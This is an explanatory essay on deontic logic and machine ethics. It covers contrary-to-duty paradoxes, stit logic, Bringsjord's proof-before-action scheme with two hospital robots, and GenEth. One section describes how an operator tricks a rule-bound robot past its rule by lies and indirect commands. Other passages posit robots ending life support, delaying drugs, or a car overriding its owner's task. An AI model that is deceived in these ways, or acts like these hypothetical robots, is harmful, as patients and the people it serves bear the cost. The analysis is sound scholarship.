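R2 applies only to what logic alone can prove, so we can't use it to go from "The patient is in pain" to "The patient ought to be in pain". The obligations it does yield are trivial, such as that it ought to be raining or not raining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) points out that even these oddly imply that something was obligatory before the universe contained any agents. Logicians keep R2 because it makes the system one of the well-understood modal logics, and few defend it as a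 truth about ethics.

The usual semantics uses possible worlds. Some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be, and O(P) is true if P is true in every acceptable world. A3 holds because there is always at least one acceptable world. The real world usually isn't acceptable, which is why O(P) doesn't imply P.

### The surgeon who doesn't operate

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm found that the system breaks down when someone fails to do what they ought to do. In Bringsjord and colleagues' version, s means that Jones performs lifesaving surgery, and t means that he tells the patient he will perform it.

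```
1.  O(s)            Jones ought to perform the surgery
2.  O(s → t)        it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient
3.  ¬s → O(¬t)      if he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient
4.  ¬s              he doesn't perform it
5.  O(s) → O(t)     from 2, by A2
6.  O(t)            from 1 and 5
7.  O(¬t)           from 3 and 4
8.  ¬O(¬t)          from 6, by A3
9.  contradiction   from 7 and 8
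```

The first four lines could easily all be true of a real hospital. Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only because Jones has broken another obligation. Such obligations are common in law. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) mentions one in the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation. Bringsjord and colleagues put Chisholm's paradox first among three threats to their method, because even a robot that always does its duty will work with people who don't always do theirs.

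Lines 2 and 3 have different forms, but giving them the same form doesn't resolve the paradox, because one of them then follows from another line. If we rewrite line 3 to match line 2, as O(¬s → ¬t), the contradiction disappears, but the new line 3 already follows from line 1. Jones operates in every acceptable world, so "If he doesn't operate, then ..." is true there however we finish the sentence. It follows equally that if he doesn't operate, he ought to tell the patient that he will. If we instead rewrite line 2 to match line 3, as s → O(t), it follows from line 4, which makes its "if" part false.

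Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, applied the theorem prover Hyper to three such formalisations of a story about a thief. The first was inconsistent and the other two contained a redundant premise. They preferred the version in which both conditionals have the form "if P, then O(Q)", because it lets us infer that someone ought to be punished from the fact that they steal. This version may be adequate for a program that only applies stored rules to known facts. It fails for a program that plans, which has to work out what it ought to do in circumstances that haven't arisen. For example, given that someone steals, this version makes "If they don't steal, they ought to be punished" true.

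The preferred version also implies that it ought to be the case that the person both doesn't steal and is punished for stealing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls this kind of result the "pragmatic oddity" and counts it against several proposed solutions.

### Posting the letter or burning it

Another paradox, which Alf Ross published in 1941, does not depend on anyone breaking a duty. It is a theorem that if you post a letter, you post it or burn it. So by R2 and A2, if you ought to post the letter, you ought to post it or burn it. Someone who burns the letter then fulfills the obligation to post it or burn it.

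Some philosophers reply that the conclusion is true but misleading, since nobody who knew that you ought to post the letter would bother to state it. This is a reasonable defence for a robot that has to fulfil all its obligations, because burning the letter still breaks the obligation to post it. The defence is less helpful with the related Good Samaritan example. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, the same reasoning shows that Smith ought to have been robbed. The problem may be that Jones's duty to help is conditional on someone having been robbed. Standard deontic logic has no good way to express conditional duties, as the surgeon's case showed.

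### When duties conflict

Suppose I promise one friend that I will meet Jones this afternoon and promise another that I won't. I then seem to have two duties, O(j) and O(¬j). These contradict each other by A3, so a robot can't record the dilemma without making its memory inconsistent.

Dropping A3 isn't enough, because the other axioms make everything obligatory:

1. Given ¬j, "if j, then q" is true for any q at all. That is a theorem.
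2. So by R2 and A2, O(¬j) gives O(j → q).
3. By A2 again, O(j → q) and O(j) give O(q).

If I carelessly make two promises that conflict, standard deontic logic implies that I ought to do everything, including burn down the hospital. Logicians call this deontic explosion. We can block it by not combining separate obligations, by not treating the consequences of an obligation as obligatory, or by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) takes the third approach and applies it to Sophie's dilemma, named after the mother in William Styron's novel who must choose which of her children will live.

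All three repairs can lose conclusions unrelated to the conflict. Suppose I also ought to visit Tom, and ought to give him a letter if I do. It should follow that I ought to give him the letter, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each repair blocks this inference. Adaptive logics recover this conclusion by suspending a principle only for the obligations that conflict.

Another approach is to reserve O for what someone ought to do all things considered. If I have arranged to meet you for lunch and my child starts choking, my duty to get the child to hospital overrides my duty to meet you. A3 then seems much more plausible. But a robot also needs a record of the overridden duty, so that it can tell you why nobody came. And in some conflicts neither duty overrides the other, as when two patients need the same ventilator and neither has the better claim.

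### Who is to see to it?

"It ought to be that the patient gets her medication" doesn't make anyone responsible for giving it to her. In a ward with two robots, each could accept the sentence and leave the medication to the other. Robots therefore need a logic that represents agents, and the usual choice is "stit" logic, short for "seeing to it that", which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began and later developed with Ming Xu.

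Stit logic describes a moment at which several futures are open. Each agent has some options, and each option rules out some of the futures. The formula [a]P, "a sees to it that P", is true if P holds in every future that a's choice leaves open, whatever everyone else does. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give the example of going to a concert. If I go, I rule out every future in which I stay at home, but my friends may or may not join me. The formula □P means that P is settled, because it holds in all the futures open at that moment, and ◇P means that P is still possible.

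These operators distinguish duties that sound alike. If Jane ought not to light a candle, she only has to leave it alone. If she ought to see to it that the candle isn't lit, she may have to lock it in a box so that nobody else lights it.

In *Agency and deontic logic* (2001), John Horty argues that "the agent ought to see to it that A" is not equivalent to "it ought to be that the agent sees to it that A". Suppose someone with $5 can either keep it or gamble it, and gambling will leave them with either $10 or nothing. If more money is better, the best future is one in which the person has $10, which requires gambling, so it ought to be that the person gambles. But we would hardly say that the person ought to gamble on those terms.

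Horty's own account, which he set out earlier in *Agency and obligation* (1996), borrows the idea of dominance from decision theory. One option dominates another if it does at least as well whatever else happens and better in at least one case. With a finite number of options, an agent a ought to see to it that P, written ⊗ₐP, if every option that no other option dominates guarantees P. Gambling is better than refraining if the agent would win and worse if the agent would lose, so neither option dominates and there is no duty to gamble or to refrain.

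Now suppose a robot can fetch a patient's medication or stay where it is, and all that matters is whether the patient gets it.

| | The nurse also brings it | The nurse is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fetches it | patient gets it | patient gets it |
| Robot stays | patient gets it | patient doesn't |

On the account that Horty rejects, the robot has no duty here, because it stays where it is in one of the three equally good outcomes. On Horty's account, the robot ought to see to it that the patient gets the medication, because fetching dominates staying and guarantees that she gets it.

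Dominance doesn't depend on how likely the outcomes are. If a painkiller works for nearly everyone but gives one patient in a thousand a rash and no relief, that one patient is better off without it. Giving the drug therefore doesn't dominate withholding it, and a robot that followed Horty's account alone would have no duty to give it.

In 2004 Yuko Murakami gave Horty's logic a set of axioms and proved them sound and complete, which means that they prove exactly the formulas that are true in all of Horty's models. The logic includes the following principles:

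```
⊗ₐ(P → Q) → (⊗ₐP → ⊗ₐQ)             the counterpart of A2
⊗ₐP → ◇[a]P                          "ought" implies "can"
□P → ⊗ₐP                             whatever is settled ought to be so
◇[a]P ∧ ◇[b]Q → ◇([a]P ∧ [b]Q)       for different agents a and b
```

The third is harmless but strange, because it implies that if it is settled that today is Tuesday, the robot ought to see to it that today is Tuesday. The fourth implies that one agent's choice can't take away another agent's option at the same moment.

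Murakami also showed that the logic is decidable, which is one reason Bringsjord and colleagues chose it for their 2006 hospital example. Their group's first program, from 2005, could check proofs in the logic, but according to Lyon and van Berkel it had no proof search that was guaranteed to finish and couldn't explain why a search had failed. Lyon and van Berkel's own algorithm always finishes, and returns either a proof or a counterexample that explains why there is none. An agent can use it to work out what its duties are, whether a choice complies with them, and whether it can still fulfil them all. However, the logic covers only a single moment, and even without obligations, the time needed to decide a formula about several agents can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

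The new operator doesn't solve the earlier paradoxes. It satisfies counterparts of A2, A3 and R2, so the contradiction about the surgeon can still be derived with ⊗ in place of O. The paradoxes of Ross's letter and the two promises also recur.

### Obligatory, given the situation

Most attempts to deal with the surgeon case replace O(P) with a two-place operator, O(Q | P), meaning "Q is obligatory, given P". A version that Bengt Hansson published in 1969 ranks the worlds from best to worst. O(Q | P) is true if Q is true in all the best worlds among those where P is true. Q is unconditionally obligatory if it is true in all the best worlds overall.

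| Rank | Jones operates | Jones tells the patient he will |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 (the real world) | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes |

All four of Chisholm's sentences are now true:

1. In the best world Jones operates, so he ought to operate.
2. Of the two worlds where he operates, the better is the one where he tells the patient. So O(t | s).
3. Of the two where he doesn't, the better is the one where he says nothing. So O(¬t | ¬s).
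4. In the real world he doesn't operate.

None of the four follows from the others, since we can make any one of them false and keep the rest true by changing the ranking, the choice of real world, or both. But this ranking also makes it true that Jones ought, unconditionally, to tell the patient he is going to operate, even though he isn't going to. The ranking supports deontic detachment, which goes from O(s) and O(t | s) to O(t). It doesn't support factual detachment, which we might want to use to conclude O(¬t), that he ought not to tell the patient this, from ¬s and O(¬t | ¬s). A logic with both steps brings back the contradiction, because it derives both O(t) and O(¬t).

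Factual detachment also has a problem. In James Forrester's 1984 example, Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her. If Doe is going to kill her, factual detachment gives him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still leave her alone. A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition can no longer be avoided. Jones ought to operate and tell the patient while he can still operate, but once it is too late, he ought to say nothing. A robot that uses this rule needs information about what people can still do as well as what they will do.

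### Whether DCEC escapes the paradoxes

DCEC's O(a, t, φ, χ) is also a two-place operator, with φ as the situation and χ as the duty. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) claims that this operator "blocks the standard list" of contradictions that arise from a one-place "ought".

On its own, the operator blocks the paradoxes. The published rules contain nothing like A2, A3 or R2, so no duty follows from another, and two opposite duties don't contradict each other. Ross's paradox can't be expressed, because χ must be a statement that someone does or doesn't perform an action, and "post or burn" is neither. But the lack of such rules also prevents a robot from drawing sensible conclusions from its duties. For example, it can't derive a duty to give Tom a letter from the duty to visit him and the duty to give him the letter if it visits.

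The rules about intention also bring back the contradictions. As the akratic guard's case showed, those rules imply that an agent that knows its duty carries it out. So if Jones knows that he ought to operate, he operates, which contradicts the fourth of Chisholm's sentences. Similarly, if an agent knows that it has two opposite duties, the rules imply that it both does the action and doesn't do it. Govindarajulu and colleagues note that their model leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions. But we have contrary-to-duty obligations mainly because people knowingly fail in their duty.

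Forrester's example would be a problem even if agents could fail to carry out their intentions, because the rule that turns a duty into an intention doesn't require the situation to be unavoidable. If Doe believes that he will kill his mother, and accepts that in that case he ought to do it gently, he forms the intention to kill her gently. To prevent this, DCEC's designers could add a premise to the rule that the agent can no longer avoid the situation.

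### Asimov's First Law as a formula

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics is that a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Bringsjord and colleagues left it out of their main example because it needs a more expressive logic than the ones they had described. In a note they give the sort of formula it would take, which in the notation used here is:

```
∀x ∀y ∀p ((robot(x) ∧ human(y)) → (injurious(p, y) → ⊗ₓ¬p))
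```

For any robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p doesn't come about.

The language needs quantifiers over robots and humans, which Murakami's logic lacks because it is built on propositional logic. The language also needs an operator for what a robot ought to see to. The variable p is the hardest part to accommodate. In injurious(p, y) it stands for a thing that has a property, as names do in first-order logic, but after ⊗ₓ it stands for a whole sentence. First-order logic doesn't allow one variable to stand for both.

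DCEC can quantify over agents and actions, so it can express a ban on every harmful action. The clause about inaction is harder to express because every duty in DCEC is a duty to perform or not perform an action. If we wrote that the robot ought to perform any action that would prevent harm, it would have to both shout and push when either would save someone from a falling ladder.

The formula is also too strong. A robot can't prevent some injuries, perhaps because they happen on another continent. The formula still implies that it ought to prevent them, and Horty's principle that "ought" implies "can" then implies that it can, which is a contradiction. A designer would have to restrict the law to injuries the robot can prevent. The restricted law can still yield a contradiction, however. A surgeon's cut and a burst appendix both injure a patient, and if the robot can prevent either but not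 both, it has two duties that it can't fulfil together. The designer could avoid this by letting "injurious" mean "harmful on balance", but that would hide the hardest ethical judgements inside one predicate.

### What is still in dispute

José Carmo and Andrew Jones have worked on contrary-to-duty obligations since the 1990s. Their system separates what someone ideally ought to do from what they actually ought to do given what people have decided. In the example of a doctor who decides not to operate, he ideally ought to operate and tell the patient, but he actually ought to say nothing. The two duties don't contradict each other because they have different logical operators. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes duties too easy to escape, since the doctor can still change his mind and his decision shouldn't cancel his duty to operate.

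Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found a different fault in their latest system, published in 2022, and checked the argument in the proof assistant Lean. It concerns an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F:

1. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. Given that it is C or D, it ought to be C.
2. Whether something is obligatory depends only on which of the available grades satisfy it. So in both situations the grade ought to be "A or C".
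3. What is obligatory in each of two situations is obligatory in the two combined. So given A, B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
4. What is obligatory stays obligatory in a narrower situation, as long as it is still possible. So given B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
5. A is no longer available. So by the principle in step 2, the grade ought to be C.

A student who can't get an A therefore ought to get a C rather than a B. Hansson's ranking avoids this result because it doesn't satisfy the principle in step 4. If A is the best grade, "A or C" is obligatory while A is available, but when A is unavailable, the best remaining grade is B. Kjos-Hanssen also proved that the strongest version of Carmo and Jones's 1997 system allows at most one forbidden world when the number of worlds is finite. This is too few for the surgeon, who fails to operate in two worlds.

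Other researchers treat norms as defaults. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) lets a rule produce an obligation only if the obligation is consistent with the facts. Its example is a manager who ought to review a budget and submit it, but ought not to submit it without a review. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses answer-set programming, a kind of logic programming suited to defaults, and treats norms as constraints that other considerations can pre-empt. Both avoid Chisholm's contradiction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an earlier theory of this type confuses breaking a duty with having it overridden, and the same difficulty may apply to these two. If Jones is merely lazy, nothing has overridden his duty to operate, and the hospital's records ought to show that he broke it.

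Attaching dates to duties helps in some cases. If I promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, I have a duty until Friday to keep the promise and, if I break it, a duty afterwards to apologise. But Doe would kill his mother and do it gently at the same moment, so dates cannot separate his duties.

The legal theorist Jaap Hage, whom Kjos-Hanssen quotes, thinks that deontic logicians have been trying to reason at once about what would be ideal and about what to do in the world as it is. Hage doubts that one logic can do both unless it keeps them in separate parts. This separation would suit a robot, which could use the first part to record failures and the second to choose its next action. But someone would still have to decide which failures the second part should treat as fixed. If Jones tells a robot assistant that he won't operate, and the robot treats his refusal as fixed, it will make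 sure that nobody promises the patient an operation. Otherwise, it may try to change his mind or look for another surgeon.

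## Proving an action permissible before a robot takes it

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible. They were responding to the technologist Bill Joy and others who feared that powerful machines would inevitably behave immorally. Proofs would let people know in advance that a robot would follow its ethical code, for reasons they could read in plain English.

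### From a code to an action

The method goes like this:

1. Human overseers choose an ethical code and write it in English. It includes rules for the particular job, such as which medical procedures a robot may carry out and when.
2. Engineers translate the code into formulas of a deontic logic.
3. They add general truths that have nothing to do with ethics, for example that "later than" is transitive.
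4. They add local facts, such as the hospital's floor plan.
5. Before each meaningful action, the robot looks for a proof from all these formulas that the action is permissible.
6. If it can't reach a verdict, it suspends its behaviour while people investigate, using an interactive theorem prover.

Step 5 requires a very thorough code. Suppose a code forbids ending life support and doesn't mention curtains. The robot can't prove that opening the curtains is permissible, because the lack of a rule against an action doesn't prove the action is allowed. It would have to call a doctor and ask. Bringsjord and colleagues say a real code would label every basic action as permissible, obligatory or forbidden. The labels would have to vary with the circumstances, since opening the curtains might be wrong beside a patient who has just had eye surgery.

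Step 6 is needed because proof search can fail. Bringsjord (2006) explains in the lecture slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* that people have to help "because machines are such dim reasoners". That description is now badly outdated, but step 6 is still necessary because no prover can settle every question in an undecidable logic.

### Two robots in an intensive-care ward

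Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support, who should gradually come off it as her strength returns. Robot 2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, who needs a very costly drug. Each robot can do something terrible. Robot 1 can end its patient's life support without authorisation so that five people on waiting lists can have her organs ("term" in the formulas). Robot 2 can delay its patient's medication to save the hospital money ("delay").

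There are four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for Robot 1, and O is a common-sense code for Robot 2. J\* and O\* extend these to both robots. With ⊗₁ for "Robot 1 ought to see to it that" and ⊗₂ for the same duty in Robot 2, the codes are:

```
J  → ⊗₁ term
O  → ⊗₂ ¬delay
J* → J        J* → ⊗₂ delay
O* → O        O* → ⊗₁ ¬term
```

Translating between English and formulas is error-prone even on this scale. In the English that Bringsjord and colleagues print beside J\*, Robot 1 has the duty to delay the medication, but in their formula, Robot 2 does.

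They then rank the outcomes with plus and minus signs instead of numbers, to avoid suggesting that the ranking has to be utilitarian.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the drug on time | +!! (best) |
| keeps life support on | delays the drug | − |
| ends life support | gives the drug on time | −! |
| ends life support | delays the drug | −!! (worst) |

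The four queries suppose each code in turn and ask whether the best outcome follows. For O\*, writing [1] for "Robot 1 sees to it that", the proof is:

1. O\* is in force.
2. So O is in force, and Robot 1 ought not to end the life support: ⊗₁¬term.
3. By O, Robot 2 ought not to delay the drug: ⊗₂¬delay.
4. Both robots do what they ought to do: [1]¬term and [2]¬delay.
5. By the first row of the table, the outcome is +!!.

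None of the codes J, O and J\* guarantees the best outcome. J gives Robot 1 a duty to end its patient's life support, and J\* adds a duty for Robot 2 to withhold the drug, so obedient robots would do harm under either code. Under O, Robot 2 behaves well and Robot 1 has no duty either way, so the best outcome is possible but not guaranteed.

Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that their technique will select O\*, as the only code that leads to the best outcome. But the prover only works out which code serves a given ranking of outcomes. The ranking already contains the ethical judgement, and people still have to defend it. This ranking leaves out the five people who need organs. If the overseers counted those five lives, they might rank "ends life support, gives the drug on time" first. None of the four codes guarantees that outcome by itself, though J and O together would.

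Suspending action can also cause a problem on the ward. Suppose Robot 2 can't prove that a dose is safe, so it stops and calls a doctor while its patient waits in pain. People can see that this isn't the delay the code forbids, because its purpose isn't to save money. But the formula contains only the symbol "delay", so a robot that applies it to every late dose would break O by following the safety procedure. To prevent this, the engineers would have to write the purpose into the formula, but this logic has no operator for intention.

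### The premise that robots obey

Line 4 of the proof doesn't follow from lines 1 to 3, because having a duty isn't the same as fulfilling it. It needs a further premise, which in the notation used here is:

```
⊗ₐ⊗ₐP → [a]P
```

If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it sees to it that P. Bringsjord and colleagues call such doubled obligations "stringent", and regard them as more demanding than ordinary ones. The codes contain only single obligations, so the premise doesn't seem to apply to them. Horty's logic closes this gap:

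1. Suppose ⊗ₐP. In this logic, an agent's duties at a given moment depend on its options and how good their outcomes are, and not on which option it picks. So ⊗ₐP holds in every future still open, which means it is settled: □⊗ₐP.
2. It is a principle of the logic that whatever is settled ought to be so. So ⊗ₐ⊗ₐP.
3. By the premise, [a]P.

Every obligation is therefore stringent, and the premise amounts to claiming that robots always do what they ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that its formula has the same form as a well-known theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. But the premise can't be a theorem of Horty's logic, because that logic can describe a robot that ought to fetch a patient's medication but stays where it is.

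When Murakami (2007) retells the example in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, she treats the premise more plainly, listing it as a "key assumption" supplied to the prover. She also thinks the logic's account of action is too simple. In her simplified version, an agent's choice is a set of possible worlds, which leaves out how long the action takes and what could interrupt it, such as a broken lift after a robot has chosen to deliver a drug.

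### The same ward in Hyper

Furbach and colleagues, who used the theorem prover Hyper on the story of the thief, also re-encoded the ward example. They replaced Horty's logic with standard deontic logic, relying on a claim that the two are not essentially different. They then translated the result into a description logic, a decidable kind of logic often used to classify things, and from there into Hyper's input format.

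Their query asks whether O\* is compatible with some acceptable world in which the best outcome fails.

1. Suppose O\* is in force and w is such a world.
2. Since w is acceptable, the robots fulfil both duties there: Robot 1 doesn't end the life support and Robot 2 doesn't delay the drug.
3. The table of outcomes holds in w too, so the outcome there is +!!. This contradicts the supposition.

Step 3 works only because Furbach and colleagues added formulas that make the table hold in all acceptable worlds as well as the real one. Hyper found the contradiction in 0.048 seconds, or about 2.6 seconds including the last translation. It found no such guarantee for the other three codes.

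This proof doesn't need the premise that robots obey, but its conclusion is weaker. Furbach and colleagues write that under O\* the best outcome "will come to pass", but Hyper proved only that it ought to. Their formulas are consistent with a ward in which O\* is in force and both robots ignore it. The re-encoding is useful independent confirmation that the right duties follow from O\*, but what happens in the ward still depends on whether the robots carry out those duties.

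### Proof, testing and the ward itself

Bringsjord and colleagues hold that only testing and proof can establish that software deserves trust, and that testing is unreliable. Bringsjord writes more bluntly in his slides that "enumerative induction will get us killed."

The argument is strong because the number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of relevant facts. If a robot's situation depends on just 30 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion possible situations. Testers may try a few thousand of them, but a proof of a statement about every situation covers them all.

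A valid proof that an action is permissible can still rest on false premises. Suppose the local facts include that the patient in bed 4 is in pain and may have a certain drug. Overnight, a nurse moves that patient and puts someone else in bed 4. If the local facts aren't updated, the robot can still prove that giving the drug to the patient in bed 4 is permissible. The premise about obedience can also be false, if a gripper slips or a motor sticks.

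The philosopher James Fetzer made a general version of this objection in 1988. He argued that program verification is impossible because no proof about an abstract program can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, replies that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is equivalent to "true", the proof takes a single step, so verification is clearly possible. Ladkin is right that verification is not impossible. But every program meets that specification, including one for a robot that disconnects its patients, so his example also illustrates that a proof shows little without a good specification.

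Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) narrowed part of the gap in *Algorithmic Ethics*. They developed a program that checks obligations in Horty's logic against a model of a whole system, and applied it to a published controller for a self-driving car. This check includes the car's control software, whereas the 2006 example assumes that the robots behave correctly. It still relies on a model of the car and the road.

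Formal analysis can also find faults in the rules themselves before cars use them on the road. Shea-Blymyer (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, translated into deontic logic rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed standard for self-driving cars, and derived undesirable consequences from them.

Proof therefore can't replace testing, but it can make testing more useful. Once engineers have proved that the right action follows from the ethical code and the facts, they no longer need thousands of trials to check that reasoning. They can concentrate on testing whether the robot has its facts right and whether it does what it has decided to do.

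### Four million formulas

Bringsjord and colleagues expect that, for a particular setting, the code, the general truths and the local facts will total no more than four million formulas. They don't explain how they reached this figure. They argue that provers could already handle this many formulas fast enough, and cite a pilot study from Project Halo, in which three teams built programs to answer chemistry questions meant for school-leavers.

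The pilot provides only modest support. On an exam with 100 questions, many of them in several parts, the fastest program took about two hours, or more than a minute per question. After improvements it took nine minutes, or about five seconds per question, but another program took 27 hours even after its makers worked on it. Five seconds might be acceptable when a robot is planning its rounds, but not when a patient is falling out of bed. The number of formulas is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a few formulas about what one person believes another intends can take longer to reason about than a large table of room numbers.

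Writing the formulas may be harder than reasoning with them. According to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*, the project's pilot covered 70 pages of chemistry at $10,000 per page. If one person checked a formula every minute, checking four million would take about 33 years of full-time work. Engineers could generate many formulas automatically from floor plans and drug databases, but someone would have to write and check the ethical ones carefully, because an error in them could let a robot prove that a killing is permissible.

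Bringsjord and colleagues also admit that their approach is "impotent" if people can't formulate a code for the robot. They recommend that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear English. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't exclude J\*, which is perfectly clear. Under J\*, Robot 1 ought to end its patient's life support, and in Horty's logic whatever an agent ought to do is also permissible. The robot can therefore prove that it may kill her, which fully satisfies the method's requirement.

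### Where the code comes from

Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately favor no ethical theory. They want their technology to support whatever a robot's overseers prefer, and say that a hospital's code could even blend theories, with a utilitarian approach to doses of painkillers and a duty-based approach to mercy killing. Blending risks contradiction, because a large dose of morphine may relieve pain and also hasten death, so it could fall under both parts of the code. If one part requires the dose and the other forbids it, the code is inconsistent, and the robot can prove that anything is permissible.

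In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) criticize work of this kind for leaving out the principles a machine needs. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, derive these principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. They start from W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which bind us unless a weightier duty overrides them. Ross gave no general rule for deciding which duty takes precedence, and the Andersons' program, GenEth, is meant to learn such a rule from those verdicts.

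In one GenEth example, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. For each option, GenEth gets a score for each of five duties: avoiding collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital.

| | Collisions | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
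|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Take control | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The ethicists prefer to leave the driver in control, so GenEth learns that a difference of (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) makes an option better, and that the reverse doesn't. It begins with a principle on which every option is as good as every other, then narrows it until it fits all the verdicts. From six cases it learned that one option is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

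- It does better on staying in lane.
- It does better on avoiding collisions.
- It does better on preventing harm.
- It does better on the speed limit, and at most one point worse on harm.
- It is at most one point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

The principle fits all six cases but gives the wrong answer in others. Suppose a car can either hit a bale of hay, damaging itself, or swerve and hit a pedestrian. The Andersons use "collision" to mean damage to vehicles. Swerving therefore does better on collisions and is preferable by the second condition, while hitting the hay does better on harm and is preferable by the third. The Andersons' scheme treats this as a tie, so the car may choose either. They expect further cases to refine the principle, and one like this would repair it, but somebody has to think of it first. Bringsjord and colleagues hoped to avoid this weakness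 of learning from examples. The principle does have the advantage of being explicit, so anyone can find the mistake by reading it.

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and patients who refuse treatment. Five ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, agreement was 85%. The program had also learned from 60% of the cases in the test, so the 88% is weaker evidence of how it would handle new dilemmas than it may appear.

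Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a simpler principle that has controlled a real robot, a small humanoid called Nao that the Andersons programmed to remind patients to take their medicine. A doctor tells it when a dose is due, how much harm could result from missing it and how soon. The robot weighs the patient's welfare and safety against their right to refuse, and emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The article adds that machines shouldn't make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. That would rule out J\*, which no consensus of ethicists would support, but also robots in some of the situations where people most want help.

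Agreement among ethicists doesn't prove them right either, since they may share a prejudice. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that intuitions conflict and that the Andersons' approach doesn't satisfactorily explain when to respect autonomy. They instead derive principles from the conditions an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent, and state these principles in quantified modal logic. This could settle some disputes between ethicists, but only if they accept that ethics comes down to coherent reasons, which utilitarians generally don't.

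The two projects could be combined, with ethicists' verdicts supplying a draft code and a theorem prover checking it for inconsistencies before a robot used it. Since 2006, language models have also made it possible to give a machine a code in ordinary English, though a machine that can interpret the code won't necessarily follow it.

### Tricking a robot with a perfect code

Even with the right ethical code, a robot has to recognise what its actions will do and when people are deceiving it. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot with one rule, never to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot applies this rule perfectly, so any misconduct must come from the information it reasons with. The operator wants a red tower knocked down, but it belongs to someone who isn't there.

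1. The operator orders the robot to knock the tower down, and it refuses. The operator then steers it to face the tower and tells it to go straight. It obeys, because it has no formula linking "go straight" to the tower's fall.
2. The designers add that formula. The operator says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. The robot believes whatever it hears, so it drives into the tower.
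3. The designers make it trust its sensors over what people say. The operator says that the owner has just given the tower away, which no sensor can check. Down it goes again.
4. The designers make the robot stop believing anyone who has given a forbidden order. This defeats the operator. But it also defeats an honest user who forgot which tower was whose, because the robot won't listen to the explanation.

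The first trick is the frame problem in a moral setting. The red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it, and a designer can't list every such possibility. Even if the robot had rules for all of them, it might spend so long looking for tricks that it never got anything done.

The others depend on what the operator believes and intends. An operator is acting wrongly if they know the rule, realise that the order will destroy the tower, and still want the robot to carry it out. Briggs suggests that the robot ask questions. If it points out that going straight will knock down the red tower, an honest operator will apologise and give a different order.

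Logicists have since built tools for both kinds of problem. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic can represent someone as mistaken about which tower is whose, just as Sally was mistaken about her marble, and the 2021 adjudicator of Bringsjord and colleagues weighs contradictory reports. Neither tool would save the red tower, because the operator is the only witness to the supposed gift and there is no contradictory report to weigh. DCEC's rule for telling also does not allow for lies, so the robot would treat the operator as at worst mistaken about the gift.

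Briggs doesn't think any of this is impossible in principle. His argument applies to every method of choosing ethical actions, whether or not it uses logic, but it matters more for Bringsjord and colleagues' proposal because they offer proof as a guarantee. That guarantee is no use against the people most likely to misuse a robot, since anyone can defeat it with a plausible lie.

### A car that always does the most good

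Bringsjord later argued that a self-driving car can't be ethically correct if its ethical code is act utilitarianism, a popular view. Under this view, an agent ought to take whichever of the actions available at that moment produces the most happiness overall. Philosophers have long objected that this demands too much of people. On your way to buy groceries, you could give the money to a beggar and then volunteer at a nearby shelter. Something else would always be more useful than shopping, so you would never buy the groceries.

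People usually notice only a few such opportunities, but a network of cars would detect thousands. A car on its way to drive you to work might calculate that it would do more good by taking a stranger to a hospital, or by joining other cars in a plan you couldn't understand. Since driving you to work would almost never be the best thing to do, a car with this code would rarely do what you bought it for. Bringsjord thinks this is a far more serious problem than the rare emergencies in which a car must choose whom to hit.

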